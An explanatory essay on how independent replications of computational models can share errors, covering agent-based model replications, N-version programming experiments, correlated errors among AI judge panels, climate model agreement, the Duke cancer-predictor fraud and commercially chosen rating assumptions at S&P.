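These four cases became well known because something went wrong. *Using the ODD protocol and NetLogo to replicate agent-based models* (Grimm, Berger and colleagues, 2025) reports on a less selective set of 18 models, mostly from ecology and the social sciences. The replicators did the work in 2009 using NetLogo, a programming language designed for agent-based models. They had not helped to develop the models they chose. Most were experienced modelers, but three were beginners who got help from colleagues.

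Before programming anything, each replicator rewrote the original description in a standard format called ODD, for "Overview, Design concepts, Details." It has seven parts:

1. the model's purpose
2. its agents and the variables that describe them
3. the order in which things happen
4. the ideas behind its design, such as how agents learn and where chance comes in
5. the starting conditions
6. any outside data it uses
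7. the detailed rules for each process

Someone who fills in these parts will notice if the original authors never said in what order the agents act. The format is less helpful when the authors don't know what their own program does. Macy and Sato could have used it to describe every rule they had in mind and still have left out the delay for newcomers. Grimm and colleagues therefore advise modelers to describe "what your program does, not what you think the model is."

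They report reproducing a main result for 15 of the 18 models, although their table lists 14 full successes, two partial ones and two failures. Each model took 2 to 12 days to replicate, and five on average. Eight of the descriptions lacked key information. Six of these had missing or inconsistent rules or equations, and four lacked parameter values.

The table also shows that the replicators succeeded with all ten models whose descriptions had no gaps, but with only four of the eight whose descriptions had gaps. They had help from the original authors in two of those four cases.

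These results are encouraging, but the standard was low. A replication counted as a success if it qualitatively reproduced at least one main result, which is close to relational equivalence. Grimm and colleagues also deliberately avoided very complex models. A NetLogo version of a detailed trout model took about six months. They also describe a study by Donkin and colleagues, who rebuilt a fairly complex model in NetLogo and could not match the original results at any of the three levels of agreement. When Donkin's team rebuilt its NetLogo version in another system, the results again did not match. Everyone in the 2009 exercise used ODD, so the exercise cannot show how much of the success was due to the format.

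### From a mismatch to its cause

A later paper by some of the same researchers, *Errors and Artefacts in Agent-Based Modelling* (Galán, Izquierdo and colleagues, 2009), distinguishes errors, where a program does something its developer did not intend, from artefacts, where a result comes from an assumption the developer thought unimportant. The delay for newcomers was probably an error, and the forced donations between identical agents were an artefact.

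Rebuilding a model is a good way to find errors and omissions, but artefacts are harder to find. If the assumption that causes an artefact is in the description, the second programmer will copy it and the results will match, as they did for Axelrod's metanorms at 100 generations. Finding the artefact requires changing the assumption, which is a robustness check. Rebuilding still helps, because people who have programmed every rule know which ones they could have written differently.

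Finding the cause of a mismatch by trial and error quickly becomes impractical. If a description leaves ten points open, each with two reasonable readings, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible programs. Trying them all also makes a lucky match likely. If each wrong version had a 1% chance of resembling the published graphs, about ten would. Edmonds and Hales managed without the original code because they had narrowed the problem to one gap with three possible readings, and the right one fitted a whole series of published figures. Will and Hegselmann could not have found the delay by working through the article's ambiguities, because nothing in it suggested such a rule.

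*The reliability of replications* suggests how much access to code helps, though for a statistical analysis rather than a simulation. Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2025) had 85 teams try to reproduce the same study of immigration and public opinion. Teams with the original code reproduced the direction and statistical significance of 95.7% of results, compared with 89.3% for teams that had only a description. Teams with the code also matched 76.9% of results to the second decimal place, compared with 48.1% for the others. Even so, the Macy–Sato case supports Wilensky and Rand's advice to work from the paper before opening the code.

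## When do separate teams make the same mistake?

The article describing the tag model left out how to settle ties. Edmonds and Hales wrote two programs for the model and settled ties at random in both. The programs' results agreed, but because the same people had filled the gap both times, the match was no evidence that they had filled it correctly.

Two programs fail independently if learning that one is wrong about a case doesn't change the probability that the other is wrong about it. Having different people write the programs does not ensure this.

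### What the two teams must not share

Suppose again that a university team rebuilds the hospital's model of waiting times. Anything the two teams share could lead both to the same wrong number.

| What the teams share | How both could go wrong together |
|---|---|
| Code | Both programs use the same free library to draw random arrival times, and the library has a bug |
| Data | Both use arrival records that leave out patients who came by ambulance |
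| Training | Both teams learned from textbooks that assume nobody gives up waiting |
| Tools | Both teams ask the same AI model to write the difficult parts |
| Interests | The hospital's managers pay both teams, and neither looks hard for problems |
| Knowledge of the answer | The second team knows that it is supposed to get 41 minutes |

Teams that re-implement a model have to share its specification, including any gaps and mistakes, because teams working from different specifications would be building different models. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people often suspect that a shared specification causes shared mistakes, but its author knew of no published study of the question.

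Shared training is much harder for an outsider to see than shared data or a common sponsor, because two researchers who have never met may have learned the same shortcut from the same book.

### Steering toward a known answer

A replicator who knows the published number can reach it without cheating. Suppose the published average wait is 41 minutes, and the university team's first program gives 47. The team corrects one mistake and gets 44, then corrects another and gets 41. It stops looking because the numbers now match, but the program still contains a third mistake, and correcting it would have lowered the wait to 38. The match therefore partly reflects when the team stopped looking.

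Robert Millikan's famous measurement of the electron's charge was slightly too low. In a 1974 speech at Caltech, the physicist Richard Feynman said that later measurements rose gradually instead of jumping to the right value, because physicists looked hard for errors when their figure was well above Millikan's and less hard when it was close. Feynman gave no data, so his account illustrates this bias but doesn't show how large it is.

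Replicators can also steer toward a known result through the choices that a description leaves open, as Will and Hegselmann say they partly did with one detail of the trust model. Wilson (2021), in *How Reliable is Scientific Software?*, describes a study by Martin Schweinsberg and 178 colleagues that shows how much such choices can change a result. Analysts tested the same two hypotheses on the same data in whatever way they thought best, and some of the 29 analyses in the final sample showed significant effects in opposite directions. An analyst who already knew the "right" answer could have found a defensible way to reach it.

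The second team can best protect against this by finishing its program before it sees the published number. If the number is too well known for that, the team can publish its first result and list every change it made afterward. Wilensky and Rand did something like this when they published their failed first comparison.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Even teams that work separately may make the same mistakes, which makes comparing their results less effective at catching errors. Suppose two programs each give a wrong answer in 1% of cases. If they fail independently, both are wrong in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%, of cases. If half of each program's errors occur in the same cases as the other's, both are wrong in 0.5% of cases, 50 times as many. Comparing the two outputs would catch 99% of the first program's errors if the programs fail independently, but could miss half of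 them if the errors overlap this much.

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program, a computer runs all the versions at once, and the system uses the majority answer. This method should be very reliable if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

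Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million more tests and compared the output with that of a 28th program that they had carefully checked.

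The programs were good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the tests. If p₁ to p₂₇ are the programs' failure rates, independence implies that the chance of two or more failing on the same test is

P(two or more) = 1 − P₀ − P₁

where P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇) is the chance that none fails and P₁ is the chance that exactly one does. With the observed rates, this predicts about 127 such tests in a million. The actual number was 1,255, and on two of the tests eight programs failed together.

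Their published counts can also be used to estimate how many errors a second program would have caught. When one program failed, another chosen at random failed on the same test about 1.8% of the time, compared with about 0.05% if failures were independent. On average, comparing two programs would still have exposed nearly all the errors. The average is low partly because one weak program accounted for half of all the failures and mostly failed alone. Some pairs failed together much more often. One Irvine program failed on all 323 tests that one Virginia program failed.

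About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found appeared in more than one program. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at any one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of these two possibilities. Knight and Leveson attributed this to a weak grasp of geometry and saw no ambiguity in the specification. Experience did not prevent shared faults either, since the program by the most experienced real-time programmer contained several that also appeared in other programs.

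### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who helped invent N-version programming, and several of his former students attacked the study. Knight and Leveson quote the attacks and answer them one by one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics said that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults, and that a UCLA study of six programs had found very few faults identical in two versions. Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults doesn't measure how often programs fail together. In their own experiment, many of the faults that caused joint failures looked unrelated and were in different parts of the programs. Some inputs are difficult, and programs can fail on them for different reasons. The UCLA papers reported no statistical test of independence.

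Avizienis also considered the missile problem too small, since its specification was 6 pages long and UCLA's was 64. Knight and Leveson answered that the longer document prescribed algorithms and data structures, which left the programmers little room to differ.

Their best evidence came from a NASA team that collected the same kind of data on 20 programs from four universities and also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently. One of the critics, John Kelly, belonged to that team, which used a development method close to UCLA's.

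An objection from Mark Joseph matters more for replication than it did for the original dispute. He complained that the experiment counted a vote as a failure whenever most of the programs failed, even if they failed in different ways. In replication, different wrong answers would reveal a problem, so only matching ones would mislead. Knight and Leveson reported that a recount, with a separate vote on each of the 241 outputs, gave identical results. Every output was a yes or a no, so programs that got the same output wrong gave the same wrong answer. This suggests that many of the joint failures would have misled a replication.

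Knight and Leveson accepted that their result might not extend beyond one small problem, and they denied concluding that extra versions are useless. *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) reports an analysis of their data in which taking the majority answer of three programs made failures about 19 times rarer. If the programs had failed independently, failures would have been roughly 600 times rarer. For the NASA programs, the gain ranged from about 2 to 64 times depending on the test conditions, so nobody could have predicted it from one experiment.

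*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. Models from several companies worked from the same specification and produced 48 programs, in three programming languages, that passed the first 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed on 429 of a million tests, whereas 115 such tests would be expected if the programs failed independently.

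Most of the failures came from one mistake. The programs had to find the smallest circle that contains three points, but many computed the circle that passes through all three. For a long, flat triangle, that circle is far too big. Programs in all three languages made this mistake, and many pairs failed on exactly the same tests. Even so, voting helped here too, reducing the average number of failures from 387 for one program to 131 for a group of three.

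### Nine packages for finding oil

The missile programs were at most about a thousand lines long, and their answers were easy to check against a trusted version. Scientific software is often much larger, and nobody knows the right answer. *The T-Experiments* (Hatton, 1997) reports on nine commercial packages for processing seismic data, the echoes that geologists use to look for oil and gas. Rival companies developed them in secrecy, so they were about as separate as programs of this size ever are. Each had around 750,000 lines, of which the experiment used perhaps 150,000.

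Hatton and Andy Roberts, who worked at an oil company, gave all nine packages the same data. They chose 14 processing steps with published mathematical definitions and specified every setting in a 46-page document. They then compared the outputs after each step.

The packages agreed to about six significant figures after reading the data from tape. By the fourth comparison the spread was around 8%, and by the stage at which a geologist would have looked at the results it was around 100%, so the packages agreed to only one significant figure. According to a 1994 abstract that Wilson quotes, the disagreement grew by about 1% for every 4,000 lines of code. Interpreting the results reliably takes two or three significant figures, and a mistake can put a $20 million well in the wrong place.

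Earlier work had found that one package run on different computers gives results that match to about four significant figures. That is a thousand times closer than the match between packages, so the computers did not cause the differences between packages. A company that had checked its package only by rerunning it on other computers would have seen the closer match and been reassured.

The disagreements also tended to follow features of the underlying data rather than being random, and the outputs fell into distinct groups. Wilson interprets this as showing that programmers of different packages made similar mistakes. The groups are consistent with that, but Hatton's description doesn't establish it, and different packages were furthest from the rest at different steps. Averaging the nine results would mostly cancel out random errors, but errors that follow the data can look like real geology,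 and Hatton calls such differences "more likely to mislead" in *Defects, Scientific Computation and the Scientific Method*.

The developers found a fault every time Hatton and Roberts reported a conspicuous discrepancy, and correcting the fault removed the discrepancy. Some of these faults had gone unnoticed for years. This is good evidence that comparing separate programs finds mistakes that ordinary testing misses. But as the packages' results came closer together, Hatton could not say what they were converging on, because nobody can inspect the rock directly. A fault shared by all nine packages would have produced no discrepancy.

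### How many opinions a panel is worth

Statisticians can express the cost of shared errors as a number. Suppose n judgments all have errors with the same variance σ², where variance measures how widely the errors scatter, and any two of them have correlation ρ. A correlation of 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly. The variance of the average judgment is then

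variance = (σ² ÷ n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

An average of m independent judgments would have variance σ² ÷ m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of judgments:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0, ten judgments count as ten independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, three count as 1.5 and ten as about 1.8. The effective number never exceeds 1/ρ, however many judgments there are. Clemen and Winkler (1985) concluded more generally, in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

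AI models give an unusually good opportunity to measure ρ, because researchers can put the same thousand questions to all of them. Developers often ask a panel of models to judge the work of other models and accept the majority verdict. The finding that nine such judges are worth about two comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. The judges came from seven companies. On RewardBench, a test in which a judge chooses the better of two responses, the average correlation between their errors was 0.44:

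9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.44) = 9 ÷ 4.52 ≈ 2.0

In Kohli's main test, nine judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, which makes the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped, and the three pairs with the most similar errors all came from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

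Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same problem with newer models. They also showed that a panel's effective number and its accuracy are different things. These are some of their results on 400 RewardBench pairs:

| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy of one judge | ρ | Effective number | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 5 | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
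| Leading models from three companies | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six leading models and the five small ones | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three leading models had the lowest effective number, and their majority verdict was the most accurate. They are a better choice than the small models for getting the right answer, but someone who already has one leading model's verdict learns little from the other two.

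Hossain and colleagues did not identify why the better models share more of their errors. Adjusting for how difficult the questions were for the small models made almost no difference. Mistakes in the answer key may explain part of it, because when the key is wrong, accurate judges who answer correctly are all marked wrong.

The formula treats every pair of replications as equally correlated, and calculating ρ requires cases with known answers. For programs that almost never fail, even a large set of known answers is not enough. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can establish independence at the reliability that life-critical systems need. A reader of two matching hospital models can't calculate how many independent opinions they are worth, though the measured cases suggest that the number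 is often well below two.

### Agreement among climate models

Research groups around the world run dozens of climate models, and all of them project that the planet will warm as carbon dioxide accumulates. Nobody can yet check a projection for 2100, so people often cite this agreement as a reason to believe it.

Skeptics about agreement among climate models point out that the groups building them read the same papers, calibrate to many of the same observations, and sometimes borrow whole components, such as the program that simulates the ocean. Knutti, Masson and Gettelman (2013), in *Climate model genealogy*, grouped models into a family tree by their outputs and found that models with common code produced similar climates. Pennell and Reichler (2011), in *On the Effective Number of Climate Models*, estimated that 24 models were equivalent to between 7.5 and 9 independent ones. Many models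 have also shared the error, for decades, of producing too much rain south of the equator in the tropical Pacific.

The philosopher Wendy Parker argued in *When Climate Models Agree* (2011) that agreement among climate models doesn't by itself justify much more confidence in what they agree on. Research groups build the models that their knowledge and computers allow. Nobody has shown that these models cover the plausible ways of representing the climate, or that at least one of them is likely to be right about a given question.

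Elisabeth Lloyd, another philosopher, defended agreement as evidence in *Model robustness as a confirmatory virtue* (2015). Climate models share an account of how greenhouse gases trap heat, which laboratory measurements and observations of the atmosphere support separately. The models differ in other ways, such as how they represent clouds, and still produce warming. Their agreement therefore suggests that the warming comes from the account they share and doesn't depend on any one group's treatment of the rest. On this view, a shared assumption weakens the evidence only if nobody has tested it separately.

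Past forecasts provide a check that doesn't depend on agreement between models. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather and colleagues (2020) compared 17 projections of global temperature, the earliest from 1970, with what happened afterward. Ten were consistent with the observations, and the number rose to 14 when the researchers adjusted for errors in the modelers' assumptions about emissions and other influences on the climate.

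Parker objects to relying on agreement alone, and for global warming there is a good deal of other evidence. The objection has more force for a question such as how rainfall will change in one region. The result can depend on how the models represent clouds and storms, where they have known errors in common, so their agreement may come from one of those errors.

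## How did false data survive an outside review at Duke University?

When separate teams make the same error, it is usually an accident. But someone can put an error into a data file on purpose, and every team that uses the file will repeat the error, however carefully they work.

From 2006, the cancer researchers Anil Potti and Joseph Nevins of Duke University published computational models to predict which chemotherapy drugs would work for a patient. Doctors at Duke used these models to choose treatments in three clinical trials. In 2009 two outside statisticians, who had received some false data, reviewed the models and approved of them. Duke then restarted the trials, which it had paused.

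### How such a predictor works

The predictors started from the NCI-60, a panel of 60 lines of human tumor cells grown in laboratories. The National Cancer Institute (NCI), the US government's cancer research agency, publishes data on them. To test a drug, a laboratory puts cells from one line into six wells. The first well gets a starting dose, each of the next four gets a tenth of the dose before it, and the last gets none. A line is sensitive to the drug if a low dose slows the cells' growth, and resistant if even a high dose does little. Laboratories also measure the activity of thousands of genes in each line with a device called a microarray.

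Baggerly and Coombes (2009), in *Deriving Chemosensitivity from Cell Lines*, describe how the Duke team said it turned these measurements into a predictor:

1. Choose the cell lines that are most sensitive and most resistant to the drug.
2. Find the genes whose activity differs most between the two groups.
3. Build a model that takes the activity of those genes in a patient's tumor and classifies the tumor as sensitive or resistant.

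Researchers test the predictor by applying it to patients who have already had the drug. If it works, the patients it classifies as sensitive should have responded more often than the others.

The method depends on correctly labeling which cell lines were sensitive and which patients responded. If someone reverses the cell-line labels, a predictor that would otherwise work will recommend the drug to the patients least likely to benefit. Doctors are unlikely to notice. They may know that a high value of one blood marker is a bad sign, but nobody has such intuitions about the combined activity of 50 genes.

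### Fifteen hundred hours of checking

Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, statisticians at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, began checking the method because doctors there wanted to use it. They sent Potti and Nevins their first questions on 8 November 2006, according to slides by Baggerly (2026). A year later, Coombes, Wang and Baggerly (2007) reported that they could not reproduce the findings, even with the Duke team's software and lists of cell lines.

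One simple fault was that the entries in several gene lists were one row off, so the lists named the neighbors of the right genes. *Learning from the Duke Case and the IOM Translational Omics Report* (Baggerly, 2012) shows a Duke list with probe 31321 where the data gave probe 31322. Correcting the shift still left four entries in the list for the drug cisplatin that did not come from the data. The Duke paper had cited these genes as a biological reason to believe the predictor.

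The faults in the test of the doxorubicin predictor were more serious. The test used samples from 122 leukemia patients, and the Duke paper reported that 23 were sensitive and 99 resistant. The public data it cited had 94 sensitive and 28 resistant, which suggested that someone had swapped the labels. Potti and Nevins replied that the labels were accurate and posted a file of the data. Baggerly and Coombes found only 84 different samples in it. Some were repeated, including one labeled sensitive once and resistant three times. One cell line labeled sensitive was named for its resistance to doxorubicin.

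Baggerly and Coombes could find these faults because much of the original data was public. Their work was closer to tracing the data's source than to rerunning a program. The Duke file did not name its cell lines, so they compared its numbers with the NCI's table and found a perfect match for all 8,958 rows.

The fullest public account of the case is an appendix to the Institute of Medicine's *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012), which came from an inquiry requested by Duke and the NCI. According to the Institute, the Duke researchers said that nearly all the faults were clerical and had not affected the predictors or their reported performance. That could be true of a misprinted gene list, because the program might still have used the right genes. It is much less plausible for patients who were duplicated or had their labels reversed, because the predictor's accuracy is measured against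 those labels.

The two statisticians estimated that they spent about 1,500 hours on this work, or roughly nine months of full-time work for one person (Goldberg 2010, in the newsletter *The Cancer Letter*). *Nature Medicine* published their first letter alongside a reply from Potti and Nevins but rejected a second, and two other journals rejected letters about later Duke papers.

### Patients in three trials

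The first of the three trials, two for lung cancer and one for breast cancer, opened in 2007. The Institute of Medicine puts total enrollment at 127, with 47 and 24 patients in the lung cancer trials and 56 in the breast cancer trial. Goldberg, Baggerly and Coombes (2010) give a total of 109, with the same 71 lung cancer patients but 38 in the breast cancer trial. Baggerly's 2012 slides give 117.

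A Duke spokesman said the trials had not endangered patients because most of the treatments were standard or widely used. But a patient may respond to one standard drug and not to another, so a bad predictor can lead a doctor to withhold the drug that would have worked.

Bradford Perez, a medical student in the laboratory, had also seen problems. Documents that Goldberg later obtained show that Perez wrote a three-page report about them and that Duke's deans received a warning in the spring of 2008. According to The Cancer Letter, Nevins tried to persuade Perez not to send a letter about his concerns and promised to review the data himself. Perez took his name off Potti's papers.

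### The review of 2009

In September 2009 Baggerly and Coombes published their full analysis and warned that the trials might be putting patients at risk. The NCI, which had found similar discrepancies in a proposal for another trial, contacted Duke. Duke stopped enrolling patients in October. Its institutional review board, the committee that protects research participants, commissioned two outside statisticians to review the work and kept their names secret.

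The board asked the reviewers whether the Duke researchers had adequately addressed the errors that Baggerly and Coombes had reported, and whether the methods were still valid, both as first developed and as used in the trials. It did not ask them to establish whether the data were genuine. The reviewers relied on data from the Duke investigators. Potti had helped prepare those data, according to the *Summary of comments of Dr. Lisa McShane* (2011), a record of what an NCI statistician told the Institute of Medicine.

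While the review was under way, the Duke team posted new data on its website, including gene measurements from 59 ovarian tumors that it had used to test the cisplatin predictor. Baggerly found that 43 of the 59 were mislabeled. In the other 16, the gene labels were so scrambled that he could not tell which tumors the measurements came from. He sent Duke a report on 9 November. In the covering letter, he wrote that the sensitivity, sample and gene labels were all wrong, in ways that could give patients the wrong treatment. Within a week the data had disappeared from the website.

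Duke's leaders withheld this report from the reviewers at Nevins's request. Samuel Reich (2011), in *Cancer trial errors revealed*, reported that university officials had admitted holding back information from the reviewers. Two deans said they had wanted to let the data "speak for themselves" and avoid biasing the review. But reviewers who have only a mislabeled file cannot tell that it is mislabeled. Had they received the report, they could have checked each of Baggerly's claims themselves.

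The reviewers were also wrong about how Duke was using the predictors. They agreed with Nevins and Potti that no trial was using the predictor for the drug pemetrexed, so it could not endanger patients. But one of the lung cancer trials was using it to choose treatments.

In December the reviewers concluded that the approach was "viable and likely to succeed." Duke restarted the trials early in 2010 and said the review had strengthened confidence in the method. Later that year, a Duke spokesman acknowledged that the files the reviewers examined had included the mislabeled tumor data.

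### Why the review was not a replication

The reviewers wrote that they could not find a detailed enough description of the methods "to independently replicate the findings of the papers." They worked out what the Duke team had done by reading code written by William Barry, a statistician at Duke. They then developed what they called a "parallel approach," used it to build their own doxorubicin predictor, and inferred that the method could produce valid predictors in general.

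The reviewers had therefore shown only that one predictor of this type seemed to work on the data they used. According to Baggerly's slides, they did not try to reproduce the published results exactly, so their work was neither a rerun nor a re-implementation. Duke nevertheless announced that the reviewers' "own independent analysis" had confirmed the published methodology, though only the analysis could be called independent, not the data. Outsiders could not see this until May 2010, when Goldberg published the confidential review, which he had obtained through a freedom of information request.

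After reading the review report, Baggerly and Coombes also pointed out that Duke papers had reported better-than-chance doxorubicin predictions both with the correct cell-line labels and with the labels reversed. Reversing the labels should turn good predictions into bad ones. Frank Harrell, a statistician at Vanderbilt University, told Goldberg that if predictions still work after serious labeling errors, either luck is involved or the analysis hardly depends on the data. A third possibility is that someone changed the test data to fit the predictions.

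### The NCI tries to reproduce the results

In April 2010 the NCI discovered that it was partly funding one of the lung cancer trials. As a funder, it could demand the data and code behind the cisplatin predictor, which Baggerly and Coombes could not do. In June, McShane wrote that the NCI had been "unable to reproduce any of the results" in the published paper on this predictor, according to the Duke Chronicle's *NCI questioned Potti research even after Duke review* (2011).

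One of those results came from ovarian cancer cell lines whose sensitivity to cisplatin the Duke team had measured itself. The paper contained a graph of the predictions against these measurements, and the NCI's statisticians compared it with the graph produced from Potti's files. The measurements in the two graphs differed. The statisticians reasoned that they should have matched even if the team had changed its predictor since publication, because a new predictor could not change how the cells had responded.

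In both graphs the predictions matched the measurements far better than chance would explain (p < 0.001). Potti emailed McShane that he was disappointed she saw the failure to "EXACTLY reproduce the same figures" as a major concern, since he assumed she too had found the predictor valid. If relational equivalence had been the standard, this test would have counted as a successful replication. The NCI noticed the changed measurements only because it had insisted on reproducing the published values.

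### What the original measurements showed

On 29 June the NCI told the Duke team to search its laboratories for the original data. Barry found the records of the ovarian cell-line experiments, and the sensitivity values in them differed from those the NCI had received. The predictions were significantly associated with the supplied values but had no association with the original ones.

Duke found similar problems in other data. One file had data on 133 breast cancer patients from MD Anderson, of whom 34 had responded to treatment and 99 had not. Someone had reversed the labels of 24 patients, 12 in each direction, so the totals stayed the same and checking them would not have revealed the change.

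A small calculation shows how much 24 reversals can do. Suppose a useless predictor picks 34 of the 133 patients as likely responders. About a quarter of them will have responded, and so will about a quarter of the rest. Now suppose someone relabels 12 of its false hopes as responders and 12 of the responders it missed as non-responders:

| | Responded, among the 34 predicted to respond | Responded, among the 99 predicted not to |
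|---|---|---|
| True labels | 9 (26%) | 25 (25%) |
| After 24 reversals | 21 (62%) | 13 (13%) |

The totals and the number of reversals come from the Duke case, but the predictor is invented. In the real case, too, the predictor appeared to work with the altered labels but not with the correct ones. The Duke reviewers had tested their own doxorubicin predictor on MD Anderson patients who received the same combination of drugs. If they had the altered file, it could have made their predictor look better as well.

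### A test with the outcomes hidden

The NCI had earlier used a stricter test on another Duke predictor, which was supposed to identify lung cancer patients at high risk of a relapse. Before approving a large trial, the agency sent Potti gene measurements from about 150 tumors but did not tell him what had happened to the patients. The patients he predicted would do better did worse. Hiding the outcomes makes deception harder because nobody can adjust predictions to fit outcomes they don't know.

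The NCI then let Potti look for the cause of the failure, and he eventually submitted new predictions that seemed to work. These were weaker evidence, because he already knew that the first set had failed and could infer that reversing most of them would help. The new set reversed about 70% of the predictions for tumors his team had not used before, compared with 20% to 30% for tumors it had used. The team said it had adjusted the measurements for differences between laboratories and had not changed the model.

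The NCI approved the trial only on condition that the predictor would not influence anyone's treatment. It obtained the code in late 2009 and could not reproduce the improvement. Goldberg, Baggerly and Coombes (2011) report that the NCI also found that the program gave different answers on different runs. When the NCI ran the same data again, about 20% of patients on average moved between high and low risk.

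Nevins claimed in 2009 that a European study had tested the chemotherapy predictors with the outcomes hidden. His European coauthors denied it and said they had sent Duke the outcomes along with the gene data. A claim like this can be checked by asking the people who were supposed to keep the outcomes secret.

### The end of the trials

In July 2010, before Duke had found the altered measurements, The Cancer Letter reported that Potti had falsely claimed to be a Rhodes scholar. Duke put him on leave and suspended the trials again. The newsletter maintains that the trials stopped only because of its report, but Baggerly and Coombes think the NCI would soon have acted anyway. Any non-specialist can check a credential, which may be why the false claim had a faster effect than nearly four years of statistical argument.

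In October Nevins told his coauthors that he was retracting the cisplatin paper. His reasons were the 43 mislabeled tumors and 16 unidentifiable ones that Baggerly had reported to Duke almost a year earlier. Duke ended the trials, and Potti resigned in November. Retractions followed in *Nature Medicine*, the *New England Journal of Medicine* and other journals.

The Office of Research Integrity, part of the US Department of Health and Human Services, concluded in *Findings of Research Misconduct* (2015) that Potti had altered data to make predictors look more accurate. It found that he had reversed the 24 breast cancer labels, switched the outcomes of 46 of 89 patients in a file for testing the lung cancer predictor, and changed the cisplatin values in the data he gave the NCI. It also found that he had reported false data in nine papers, all since retracted. Potti neither admitted nor denied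 the findings, but he agreed to five years of supervision if he returned to research funded by the US Public Health Service.

### What replication caught and what it missed

Attempts to replicate the work exposed shifted gene lists, missing methods and results that nobody else could obtain. They also led to the discovery of the altered measurements, because the NCI demanded the original records after it failed to reproduce the paper. If Duke's reviewers had tried to reproduce the published numbers, they would probably have failed too, and the trials might not have restarted.

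But the NCI's rerun failed only because the files it received did not match the paper. A more consistent deceiver would have kept the altered file and published results from it. Both the rerun and an accurate re-implementation using the same file would then have succeeded, as in the hospital example with falsified arrival records.

The people who identified false data needed other records to compare them with. Baggerly and Coombes had public records of the leukemia patients, and MD Anderson had its own list of which breast cancer patients had responded. The cisplatin measurements came from Duke's own experiments, so showing that they were false required access to the laboratory's original records. Baggerly and Coombes could not have shown this from the files they were given, no matter how long they studied them.

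## How else can a misleading model pass an honest replication?

At Duke, the laboratory's original records exposed the altered measurements. Such records don't help when a model's data are genuine, its code works and its authors report its output accurately. The model can still mislead because someone may have chosen its assumptions to suit an answer, hidden failed attempts or overstated what the result means.

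### Assumptions chosen for the answer they give

Suppose the hospital's managers want a forecast wait of less than 45 minutes. In a simple textbook model of a queue, patients arrive at random and one team sees them one at a time. The average wait W is

W = ρ · s ÷ (1 − ρ), where ρ = a · s

Here a is the number of arrivals per minute, s is the average number of minutes the team spends on a patient, and ρ is the share of time the team is busy. With 200 patients a day, a is 200 ÷ 1,440, or about 0.139.

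| Minutes per patient | Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 6.25 | 87% | 41 minutes |
| 6.50 | 90% | 60 minutes |
| 6.75 | 94% | 101 minutes |

If the hospital's records are consistent with all three values of s, the managers can choose 6.25 without stating anything false. A university team that rebuilds the model from its specification will also use 6.25 and get 41 minutes. Only a robustness check, like those on the economics articles, would show how much the result depends on that choice.

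In *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers*, Foss (2014) singles out the finance scholar Paul Pfleiderer's phrase "theoretical cherry picking," which means choosing assumptions for the results they produce. The rating agency Standard & Poor's (S&P) provides a documented case of commercial pressure on a model. It used a program called CDO Evaluator to help rate collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which are bundles of loans or bonds that banks divide into slices and sell to investors. The banks that created the CDOs paid S&P for the ratings.

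The Justice Department's *Annex 1* is a statement of facts that S&P agreed to when it settled a lawsuit in 2015. It describes how the head of S&P's CDO group set goals in 2004 for an update of the program. He wanted ratings of one type of CDO to improve by two or three notches, to raise S&P's market share, and he wanted little change for another type that already brought in business. He resisted a senior analyst's proposed changes because he thought S&P would lose business. He also told staff to test his own table of default assumptions with customers, and later said the decision was "in part based upon business decisions, considerations."

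S&P never adopted that table. But in July 2005 it slowed the release of the new version after an investment bank complained that S&P would lose its advantage over rival agencies. From February to July 2007, S&P kept rating CDOs backed largely by risky mortgages without adjusting its criteria, although its own analysts expected to downgrade many of the underlying securities. Anyone who applied the same criteria to the same securities would have reproduced those ratings.

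S&P paid $1.375 billion to settle. According to the Justice Department, S&P admitted that business concerns had affected decisions about its models. It did not admit wrongdoing, and a spokeswoman told The Washington Times (2015) that the settlement contained no findings that S&P had broken the law. The agreed facts establish the motive and the delays, but not how much a different model would have changed any particular rating.

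### One result from many attempts

A modeler can also let chance do the work. Suppose she tests 40 useless variants of a forecasting rule on past data, and each has a 5% chance of looking statistically significant. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87

Suppose a researcher tries 40 variants of a model and one performs well by chance. She publishes that variant with its code, data and seed, and does not mention the other 39. A rerun matches her result exactly. A re-implementation tested on the same data should match too, because the chance pattern is in the data.

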